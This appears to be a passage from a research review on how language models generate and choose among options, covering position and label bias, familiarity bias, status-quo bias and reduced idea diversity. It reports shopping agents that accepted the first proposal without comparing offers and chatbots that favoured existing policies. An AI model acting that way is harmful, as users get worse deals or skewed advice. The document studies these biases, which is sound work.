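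One remedy for anchoring is to have one model challenge the leading diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation study by Yuhe Ke and colleagues in which several AI agents discussed difficult medical cases, with some playing devil's advocate. Accuracy rose from 0% to 76%.

That is a large improvement, but the starting accuracy was 0%, so the discussion could not have lowered it. In ordinary practice, many first diagnoses are right, and a challenger may talk the model out of some of them. Suppose a model diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly. Correcting 76% of the 30 errors would gain about 23 correct diagnoses, but overturning a third of the 70 correct ones would lose about as many. A fair test would need to include cases where the first diagnosis is right. It would also need a group of agents with no assigned challenger, to separate the effect of the role from the effect of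 more discussion.

A challenger may also fail to suggest the missing diagnosis, since another copy of the same model may have the same default answers. It could still have helped the man with the lump on his ankle by asking why else he might be taking those drugs.

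## What distorts a model's choice among options already listed?

Suppose the clinic manager collects thirty measures from several sessions and asks a second model for the best five. She will never see the other twenty-five, so a bad shortlist can undo the benefit of a wide search. The second model should choose by content, but its choice may also depend on an option's place in the list, the letter labeling it, how familiar it is, when it arrives and whether it is already in use.

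### Telling position from letter

A model may favor an option because of its place in the list, such as first or last (position bias), or because of the letter or number attached to it (label bias). The two are hard to separate in an ordinary list because option A is also first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers to exam questions through positions A to D and found that some models avoided D. That test can't show whether they avoided the letter or the last place.

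To separate the two, someone has to swap the letters as well as the order. Here a model chooses between same-day appointments and telephone follow-up:

| List shown to the model | Chooses by content | Always picks the first | Always picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Same-day, B. Telephone | Same-day | Same-day | Same-day |
| A. Telephone, B. Same-day | Same-day | Telephone | Telephone |
| B. Same-day, A. Telephone | Same-day | Same-day | Telephone |
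| B. Telephone, A. Same-day | Same-day | Telephone | Same-day |

The model that chooses by content picks same-day appointments in both orders and under both letters. Most people would try only the first two lists, which reveal a bias but not which one, because the two biased models give the same answers. Those models differ on the third list, which keeps the original order but swaps the letters. *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026) illustrates position bias with the second list's arrangement, but a preference for the letter A would explain the result equally well.

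Studies in 2023 and 2024, mainly using multiple-choice exams, established that the order of options and the letters labelling them both bias a model's choice. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects across several models and tasks. Chujie Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the field's main measure of selection bias, attributed much of the bias to a built-in preference for certain letters. The preferred letter varies by model, and in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3 favoured D and Bloomz favoured A, especially on questions they got wrong.

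### How biased are recent models?

Position still matters in recent models, but usually less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every question at A, then at B, C and D, and compared accuracy. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst position, in percentage points, with extended thinking switched off:

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
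|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most models. Size helped less consistently, and of these five models, GPT-5.2 had the largest gap in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended thinking are nearly immune to the bias, but their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with.

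A model's individual answers can be unstable even when its accuracy is similar at every position. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on law school admission questions changed 25% to 30% of small models' answers, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Shuffling changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers. Some of these changes may be random and would have occurred even if the order had stayed the same.

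Newer models still show traces of the bias. According to *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a weak model choosing among answers about videos picked the first option too often and the last too rarely. GPT-5.6 Sol did not favour the first option, but it also picked the last too rarely. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which shuffled five possible responses to international crises, Claude chose the first 22.1% of the time across 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased model.

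Exam results may understate how much the order of options affects a model's choice in other option sets. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found that order changes a model's answer mostly when the model gives its top two options similar probabilities. An exam question usually has one clearly correct answer, but several ways to shorten a clinic's waits may be about equally good.

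### Averaging over orders

The usual remedy is to ask the same question in different orders and combine the results. With two options, the software can multiply each option's probability when listed first by its probability when listed second. Here are two pairs of measures with invented probabilities:

| Pair | Option | Listed first | Listed second | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same-day appointments | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.385 |
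| 1 | Telephone follow-up | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 |
| 2 | Nurse triage | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.260 |
| 2 | Email consultations | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.210 |

Same-day appointments win in both orders. In the second pair, whichever measure comes first wins. The product favours nurse triage only narrowly, and the manager would probably be better off seeing both.

Multiplying works because each option gets the advantage of first place once. With more than two options, one reversal isn't always enough. Reversing a list of four swaps the options at A and D and those at B and C. This cancels a steady decline in preference from A to D, but not a preference for the ends over the middle. Rotating the list until every option has been in every place cancels both.

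That takes four requests for four options and ten requests for ten options, while trying every possible order would take 24 and 3,628,800 requests. If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, the software can take a majority vote instead. Choi and colleagues found that voting across all orders raised accuracy in all four models they tested this way.

Ok and colleagues tested the reversal method on 41 open-weight models and 12 exams. On exams with at least three options, moving every correct answer from a model's worst letter to its best changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average. Combining each order with its reverse cut this to 8.2 points. A method that takes less compute, which estimates a model's general preference for each letter and divides it out, cut it to 9.6 points. Only the reversal method noticeably reduced how often a new order changed a model's answer, by about a third.

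Reversal also made some mistakes harder to detect. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of these new cases, the model had already chosen that wrong answer most often. A shortlist may therefore be wrong even if it stays the same when someone shuffles the options.

A single bias score can conceal this kind of difference. Ok and colleagues show that one common score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, is a product when every option appears equally often in every place:

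bias score = share of questions whose answer changes × unevenness of those answers across letters

Suppose a model changes its answer on 40% of four-option questions when the options are reordered, and those answers split 40-20-20-20 across the letters. The standard deviation of those shares is 0.087, so the score is 0.40 × 0.087, or 0.035. Another model changes its answer on only 8% of questions but always picks A on those. Its standard deviation is 0.433, so its score is also 0.035. The first model's choice depends on the order five times as often, which matters more to someone who will ask only once.

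### Pruning the model or adding an option

Choi and colleagues tried to remove the bias by changing the model itself. They shuffled the options in a set of questions and compared the model's internal values when it answered correctly with those when it answered wrongly. They averaged the difference over 32 questions to get a rough estimate of the bias's direction. They then found the parts of the final layer that responded most strongly to that direction and set them to zero. This method, node pruning, removed about 0.002% of the model's weights.

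Their other method adds "I don't know" to the list but always takes the most probable of the original options as the answer. The idea comes from surveys, where offering this choice can improve the quality of people's answers.

On a set of school science questions, the two methods had these effects on accuracy:

| Model | No change | Pruning | "I don't know" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 65.3% |
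| Bloomz-7B | 43.9% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 69.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra option, and pruning did not help Mistral. Llama's large gain also depends on how Choi and colleagues read its answers. The 52.3% comes from comparing the probabilities of the option letters. When they let Llama write a reply and matched it to the closest option, it scored 65.7% with neither remedy. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised the score to 66.2%.

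The wording of the added option matters. On another exam, offering "I know the answer" lowered Mistral's accuracy from 46.4% to 9.7%. Pruning also requires access to the model's weights, so the manager can't use it on a commercial chatbot. Adding "I don't know" is easy, but Claude 3 Sonnet gained only 0.7 points from it on the science questions and lost 0.3 on a broader exam.

Removing the option letters may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. The test involved writing questions rather than answering them, but it suggests that letters can reduce a preference for the first position.

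### A preference for familiar options

Shuffling the options can't correct a model's preference for an option based on its content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options from 400 legal exam questions without the questions. The models could often recognize the correct answer from its wording, and moving it through all four positions barely changed their scores.

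A model that prefers familiar options will prefer them in whatever order they are listed. There is good reason to expect this preference in reward models, which developers train on human ratings to predict how people would score a text. If raters score text slightly higher for being familiar, as *Verbalized Sampling* assumes, a reward model that learns their scores accurately will do the same.

If α, the strength of that bonus, is 0.2 as in the earlier example, an option a hundred times less likely than the favourite needs 0.92 points (0.2 × ln 100) more quality to get the same score. Even a tiny α could matter for a shortlist. If all thirty of the manager's measures were equally good, a filter that kept the five highest scores would keep the five most familiar measures and drop the unusual ones that a wider search had found, because only familiarity would separate their scores.

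This follows if raters do give such a bonus, but the evidence from model judges is less direct. The judge that nearly always preferred the post-trained Olmo 3 models' less varied stories may have done so because they were typical or because they were better written. A clearer test would ask a judge to choose between a common option and a rare one that experts rated equally good, shown in both orders. A judge told to reward originality might also behave differently from one asked for the "best" option.

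### Accepting the first offer

AI agents that shop for people face a further problem, because offers can arrive one after another. Microsoft researchers studied this in a simulated market (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one.

When three identical businesses were listed in different orders to test for position bias, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% to 67% of the time. The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Even in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, the agent accepted the first proposal 60%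 of the time and the third 13.3%.

These agents seem to have accepted the first acceptable offer without waiting for others. This is premature convergence during review, and shuffling a list would not fix it. An agent could instead wait for a set number of proposals, or until a deadline, before comparing them. But a customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of several identical offers, so the acceptance rates alone don't show that anyone got a worse deal.

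In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues measured customers' gain as the value of an order that met all their requirements minus its price. When the initial search returned 100 businesses instead of three, this gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance.

Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, so early proposals are more likely to be poor, and agents accept them anyway. If so, a wider search can make the final choice worse when the agent doesn't compare what it finds. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may be less likely to accept early proposals.

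### Favouring what already exists

A model's recommendation can also depend on which option is already in use. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this with 24 policy scenarios, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one, wind turbines would pause during bird migration, reducing their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised a political staffer against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

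The size of the trade-off ranged from 1% to 100%, and each version appeared once as a new plan and once as an existing one, for a total of 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots supported existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%. Two newer models showed the same pattern.

ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, since the odds are 70 to 30 for existing plans and 34 to 66 for new ones. The larger figure may come from comparing the two versions within each scenario, which can give a higher ratio than pooling all the scenarios.

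A tendency to answer "no" could also explain the turbine example, because "no" rejects the new policy in one version and the repeal in the other. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models showed this tendency in moral dilemmas and also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Wynes and colleagues used two phrasings of each scenario, which may have reduced the problem. Asking both "Should we keep this policy?" and "Should we repeal it?" would separate the two explanations, much as swapping the letters separates label bias from position bias.

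Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the effect. Some caution about change is reasonable, since replacing a policy has downsides that a short prompt may not mention. Wynes, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), accepts that favouring the status quo may be good for proven medical advice, but considers it a problem for climate policy, where change is needed. He suggests asking the chatbot to argue for something new. The clinic manager could also describe her current booking system as the proposal and the alternative as the existing system, then see whether the recommendation changes.

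## Do people notice what an AI's list leaves out?

People tend to underestimate how much is missing from a list, even after someone tells them it is incomplete. A reviewer can reject a bad option by reading it, but she has to think of a missing option herself before she can add it.

### Cars that won't start

The best evidence on this is much older than language models. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six named branches, most of them with detailed causes such as lights left on, and a seventh called "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

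Two other groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the six branches removed. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average estimates:

| Branch | Full tree | Pruned tree 1 | Pruned tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
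| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

Students who saw the first pruned tree should have given "all other problems" 46.8%, its original 7.8% plus the shares of the three removed branches, but they gave it 14.0%. Only about 6 of the removed branches' 39 percentage points moved to "all other problems", and the rest went to the branches still visible. With the second pruned tree, students should have given it 61.1% but gave it 22.7%.

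The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the first pruned tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, but they should have given it 44.1%, judging by the mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with the students' 16%. The groups had only 13 and 16 members, so the difference may be due to chance, but knowing the subject probably helps.

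A second study produced the same pattern. People who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures as a whole were less likely. A short list of causes can therefore make a problem seem less likely to occur.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. If this carries over to AI-generated options, a list with five versions of same-day appointments also makes such appointments look more important than they are.

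The figures treated as correct in these experiments are other people's estimates, not repair records. Naming a branch seems to make people think it is more important, so those who saw the full tree may have overestimated some causes. The experiments show that people's estimates depend heavily on the list, but not which list produced more accurate estimates.

### Three explanations for the effect

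In *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how believable the story behind the fault tree was and separately recorded which causes people could think of.

Availability means that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause comes to mind less easily when it isn't on the page. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported the same underestimation among hospitality managers and favoured this explanation. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued for something closer to ambiguity in the same year. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, a person may still think of a corroded starter cable but count it under "battery". But ambiguity can't easily explain why people who saw a pruned tree thought that starting failures in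 general were less likely, since moving a cause to another branch wouldn't change the total.

Credibility means that people assume whoever drew the tree included everything important. This is often sensible, because an experienced mechanic's list probably includes the main causes, and "other" should be small. The assumption is riskier with a language model, which may leave out even answers that many people would give first, as Parikh's census found with oranges. People can't tell from a list's fluency or neat formatting that such answers are missing.

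A direct test would be to delete a known option from a model's list and ask people how complete the list looks. Handler and colleagues did something similar with medical questions, but their reviewers were models. Most research on people compares those who use a model to those who don't, so it shows how a model changes their options but not whether they notice the gaps.

### Help with defining the problem

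A model can narrow a person's options before there is any list. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomized trial with 305 MBA students. Students who used a model came up with more alternatives than those who didn't. But students who used it from problem formulation onward produced alternatives with less strategic focus, while those who used it only to generate and evaluate ideas did not.

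In *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*, Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) preregistered what appears to be the same trial. Students would read about a company with falling profits, identify possible causes, list its strategic options and pick the best. One group would work without a model, another would use one only for the options, and a third would use one for both the causes and the options.

The registration also describes how to measure focus. Two people who didn't know which group a student was in would label each option as strategic or operational. Leaving a market would presumably be strategic, and negotiating a better price from a supplier operational. Kim and colleagues planned to compare both the number and the share of strategic options. If a student has three strategic options out of five and a model adds five operational ones, the strategic share falls from 60% to 30%, even though she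 still has the same three strategic options. A fall in the number would be stronger evidence that the model had crowded out strategic ideas.

The researchers attribute this to anchoring on the model's account of the problem. If a model's answer lists delivery costs and poor scheduling as the causes of falling profits, a student may look for cheaper deliveries and better schedules without asking whether the company should be in that business. The clinic manager could have the same trouble if she asks why waits are long and the model's answer covers only the waiting room. She might then consider only how to shorten waits of minutes, not waits of days.

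Anchoring would explain why the timing of the help mattered, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, so the trial doesn't test it. The registered design also has no group that uses the model for the causes alone. Students who had it for both tasks may have relied on it more overall, which could also have affected their options. Kim and Wu (2026), in *Frameworks and strategic decision-making*, have since registered a trial on how frameworks affect the options people come up with. Their trial may help show whether ready-made ways of describing a problem have similar effects without AI.

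*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) compared people who redefined a problem by hand with people who used a model in one of three ways, and found no evidence that the model helped. In the version with a structured process, all but one participant had the model rewrite everything at least once. They evidently wanted something better than the first answer, but asking the same model again may just produce more of its usual answers.

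Even experts can let an AI system make choices for them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts worked with AI agents. The analysts followed their agents' preferences in 86% of choices about what to measure, which groups to study and how to compare and weight them. The researchers had assigned those preferences at random, regardless of which method was best. But the analysts would have made some of the same choices anyway. If each choice had two equally attractive options, they would have agreed with the agent half the time by chance.

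### What one person gains

A model's list can also contain things the person would have missed. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* gives the clearest evidence, though it concerns reasons for a decision and not the options themselves. In the study, 348 people with business strategy experience watched two pitches from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, one for a water filter bottle that later succeeded and one for a charging device that failed. They listed the pros and cons of each and predicted which would do better. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, while the comparison group had no help. Some also had a limit of three minutes per pitch.

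The researchers sorted the points into ten categories, such as costs and market size, and counted the categories each person used for each start-up, for a maximum of 20 across the two:

| | No model, no limit | Model, no limit | No model, 3 minutes | Model, 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories used | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
| Share of points on costs, funding and other non-consumer matters | 17% | 42% | 13% | 30% |
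| Correct predictions | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

Without a time limit, people with the chatbot considered more than twice as many categories as people without it. They also paid more attention to matters such as costs, funding and competitors, which the others mostly overlooked. But the improvement in their predictions wasn't statistically significant, with or without a time limit.

Some of the extra breadth came from the study's design. The researchers told the chatbot to give pros and cons along the same strategic criteria they used to sort people's answers, so in effect only one group had a checklist. A printed list of the ten categories might have helped just as much, and comparing the chatbot with such a list would show what the model itself adds.

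The longer lists also had drawbacks, and they help a reviewer only if she has time to judge what is on them. People with the chatbot reported more information overload and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. Although the tool was meant to save them work, they felt the most time pressure of any group when there was a time limit.

### What the group can lose

Everyone in a group can gain options while the group as a whole loses variety. Suppose there are twelve useful measures for shortening waits, and ten clinic managers each think of three at random. The number they can expect to cover together is

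12 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 11.3

If the managers all ask a model that gives everyone the same six measures, and they use only its list, each manager has twice as many options as before, but the group has only six in total. A manager who compares her old list with the new one will see only an improvement. To notice that the group has lost options, somebody has to compare lists from different managers.

Brainstorming experiments have found both effects in the same data. Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung gave people tasks such as finding gift ideas or designing a toy from household objects. Each person submitted one idea, and outside evaluators rated it. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that people using ChatGPT had more original and useful ideas than those using a search engine or no help.

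Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, then reanalysed the ideas to see how much they differed from one another. In 37 of 45 statistical comparisons, ideas from people with ChatGPT were significantly less varied than those from the other groups. The result held under different measures of similarity. For a toy made from a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Nine people independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while the ideas people had without AI were all different.

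The toy is the most striking example, and one of the five experiments showed no clear drop in variety. Meincke and colleagues suggest that that experiment's task left little room for variation even without AI. They also found that people often typed similar prompts, so some of the overlap came from the users. Because each person submitted only one idea, the data don't show what else they considered. ChatGPT may have given them all the same idea, or it may have given them several ideas and they picked the same one.

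Other tasks show a similar trade-off. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* summarizes four studies that its authors worked on:

| Task | Compared with | Individual results | Variety across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing eight-sentence stories with AI suggestions | Writing without AI | More creative, especially for less creative writers | Lower |
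| Finding ways to reuse waste, one person with AI | A crowd of people without AI | Better overall, but less novel | Lower |
| Writing cartoon captions | People without AI | Better on average | Lower if AI generated ideas, about the same if it only selected them |
| Writing stories with different divisions of labour | People without AI | Better if people kept charge of the ideas | Lowest if AI took creative control |

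The caption study is the most useful here because it separates writing the list from reviewing it. Variety fell when people used AI to generate ideas. When AI only selected from people's own ideas, the results were about as varied as those of people working alone. A model may still be a biased reviewer, though. If each person starts with different ideas, a model can pick the most conventional one from every list and the collection will still be varied. The same bias could do more damage with a single shared list, where it would affect every choice.

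None of these experiments compares a model with one knowledgeable colleague, which is often the real alternative. The crowd in the waste study comes closest, but a clinic manager can't easily assemble a crowd. A web search is more realistic, and the brainstorming data suggest it preserves more variety than ChatGPT but produces somewhat weaker individual ideas.

### Can users tell that their ideas are alike?

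A person who invents a "Build-a-Breeze Castle" cannot know that eight others have done the same unless she sees their submissions. Her idea may look original to her, and the evaluators may even agree.

The little evidence on users' perceptions is indirect. In *The Convergence Problem*, Brown describes a 2024 study in which 36 people used ChatGPT or other creativity tools. The ChatGPT users had more ideas, and more detailed ones, but their ideas were less distinct as a group, and they felt less responsible for them. In the start-up study, people with the chatbot also felt less ownership of their lists. When there was no time limit, their average rating was 4.96, compared with 5.59 for people without the chatbot.

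These feelings might make someone more willing to question a list, or less willing to spend time improving it. But feeling that an idea isn't entirely one's own is different from knowing that other people have the same one. In a better test, each participant would guess how many others had submitted something similar, and researchers would compare the guess with the actual number.

The start-up study doesn't show that the chatbot made its users' lists more different from one another, so it doesn't contradict the loss of variety. Chatbot users' lists were further from the average list, but that average included everyone, with or without the chatbot. Their lists could have been very similar to one another and still far from that average. Longer lists also tended to be further from it.

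### AI and the range of scientific topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for the same conflict between individual and group in 41.3 million research papers from 1980 to 2025. The papers cover six fields, including biology, medicine and physics. A trained classifier identified 310,957 of them as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

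Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into an embedding, drew batches of papers that used AI and batches that didn't, and measured the diameter of the space each batch covered. The typical diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

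Hao and colleagues conclude that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study. Their evidence doesn't quite show this, because they compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than science as a whole with and without AI. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Adding a few papers on a narrow range of topics doesn't remove other topics, although it could if scientists gave up other work to write them. Scientists may also choose their topic first and then decide whether to use AI.

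Most of this research used older forms of AI, such as image-recognition networks and statistical methods for sorting data, so it is weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot for ideas. Results for recent generative AI point the same way, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. Other large studies have found mixed links between AI and novelty, according to *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026).

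Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and had almost no relation to a topic's funding or original impact. This concentration probably explains the narrowing, and it is still relevant to option sets. It is closer to selection bias than to premature convergence, because even a thorough search of data-rich areas misses questions for which nobody has collected data.

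## How can a wider search be forced before review?

Reviewers seldom notice what a list leaves out, so the best time to look for missing options is before the review starts, which means collecting the options before judging any of them.

The advice to come up with ideas separately before discussing them is older than language models. Alex Osborn, who popularized brainstorming, held that groups come up with more ideas than individuals do. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* how later research found the opposite. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the groups' shortfall to production blocking, where people can't think of ideas while listening to someone else's. The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and colleagues set out in the 1970s, avoids this by having everyone write down ideas alone before the group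 discusses anything.

A model doesn't have to wait its turn, as people in a group do, but judging options while it lists them can still narrow its search. If it writes "same-day appointments look most promising" after the second option, that verdict becomes part of the text that influences the third. And if it tends to rate familiar options higher, judging early removes the unusual ones before anyone has compared them.

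Unusual options are worth keeping because a reviewer can discard the bad ones. Suppose two pools of ideas both average 5 out of 10, but one runs from 4 to 6 and the other from 1 to 9. The second pool is better for someone who will use only the best idea. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) makes this argument for new products and compares the search for them to prospecting for gold, where one rich site pays for many empty ones.

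Their experiments also hint that early selection can undo the benefit of a wide search. They ran 40 separate GPT-4 sessions of 30 ideas each, grouped the sessions in fours, and had GPT-4 pick and refine the best ten ideas from each group. The final 100 ideas were slightly less varied than 100 ideas from a plain request in one session, with an average similarity of 0.393 compared with 0.377. They don't report how varied the 1,200 ideas were before selection, so the low variety may instead have come from sessions repeating one another.

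### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. The ready-made prompt from Zhang and colleagues requests five responses sampled at random, either from the full range of possible answers or only from those with a probability below 0.10. To get thirty answers, a user sends the prompt six times. Asking for all thirty at once is possible, but quality drops when the number is too large.

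Zhang and colleagues reason that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical reply to any request. If asked for one joke about coffee, it gives the most typical joke. In their example, five separate requests all produced the same pun about coffee getting "mugged". The most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of different ones. They argue that asking for probabilities goes further, because the most typical reply is then something like the spread of jokes the model learned in pre-training.

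Other evidence suggests that models can describe more variety than they show. *CogGym* (2026) compared two ways of getting Gemini 3.1 Pro to match the spread of people's answers in psychology experiments. In text experiments, the median divergence from people's answers was 0.11 when the model stated the whole distribution and 0.29 when it was run ten times (lower is closer). The two methods measure different things, since the stated distribution is a prediction about people and the repeated runs show the model's own variation.

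Zhang and colleagues tested their method on creative writing with models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diversity scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from embeddings:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per session | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer after another in a conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
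| Five with probabilities, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for a plain list achieved 59% to 89% of the improvement from the first row to the fourth. But when people rated pairs of stories from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the plain list barely raised the score, from 2.74 for single requests to 2.76, while adding probabilities raised it to 3.06. For jokes, rated on the same scale, the plain list produced nearly all of the gain, raising the score from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01.

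The basic version lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, though less in larger models. Adding step-by-step reasoning, or asking for further sets of five in the same conversation, avoided this loss and improved quality in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

The extra variety can be useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems in several ways and trained a small model on each set. The model's average accuracy on three tests was 27.2% before this training. Afterward it was 26.1% with problems written one at a time, 30.5% with problems written in plain lists and 32.7% with problems written using Verbalized Sampling.

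Later evidence is mixed. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, the method added less breadth than shuffling the order of the prompt. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that the method combines well with restoring some of the model's layers to their state before post-training. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from simply adding prompts for diversity to models that look up documents before answering. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that a plain request for as many valid answers as possible produced a more varied set than asking for one or two answers at a time.

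The clinic manager should therefore ask for a list in any case, and asking for probabilities too takes little extra effort. The probabilities describe how typical each answer is, so she shouldn't read them as chances of success.

A practical variation is to assign each item on the list a different approach. *Lost in the Request* (2026) rewrote email requests in various styles, but separate calls kept producing the same stock opening. The researchers instead asked for six rewrites in one call, each with a different framing, and kept the acceptable one whose opening words they had used least. They did not test this method against others.

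### Thirty-five prompts for the same product

Meincke and colleagues compared 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for products that college students could buy for under $50. For nearly all of them, one session produced 100 ideas, and they ran ten sessions per prompt. Here are some of the results, where lower similarity means more variety:

| Source of the ideas | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.243 |
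| Short titles first, then revision and descriptions | 0.255 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| Offer of a tip | 0.374 |
| Threat to turn the model off | 0.375 |
| Plain request | 0.377 |
| Article on better brainstorming | 0.387 |
| Seven successful ideas as examples | 0.403 |
| Information about how similar the ideas were | 0.432 |

More than half of the prompts did worse than the plain request. Offering the model a tip or threatening it made little difference, and showing it good examples made its ideas more similar. Only the titles-first method, which Deng and colleagues later adapted, came close to matching the students.

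That result has some weaknesses. The titles-first prompt ran on a newer version of GPT-4 than most of the other prompts, although the researchers checked the difference on smaller sets. They also left out about 15% of the titles-first runs, in which the model classed its ideas as already bold enough and skipped the revision. The advantage disappeared after about 750 ideas. They didn't test whether the best idea in a more varied pool was better than the best idea in a less varied one.

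The rankings are from January 2024 and may not hold for current models. The finding that ideas from different prompts overlapped little may hold for longer. Someone who can't tell which prompt is best can use several and pool the results.

### Asking for less obvious options

Variety depends on how ideas differ from one another, but a request for "creative" ideas only describes each idea by itself. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) tested a request that refers to the other ideas. The study asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. All the prompts asked for something novel and appropriate, and half also asked the model to make its response stand out from others that might be generated for the same task.

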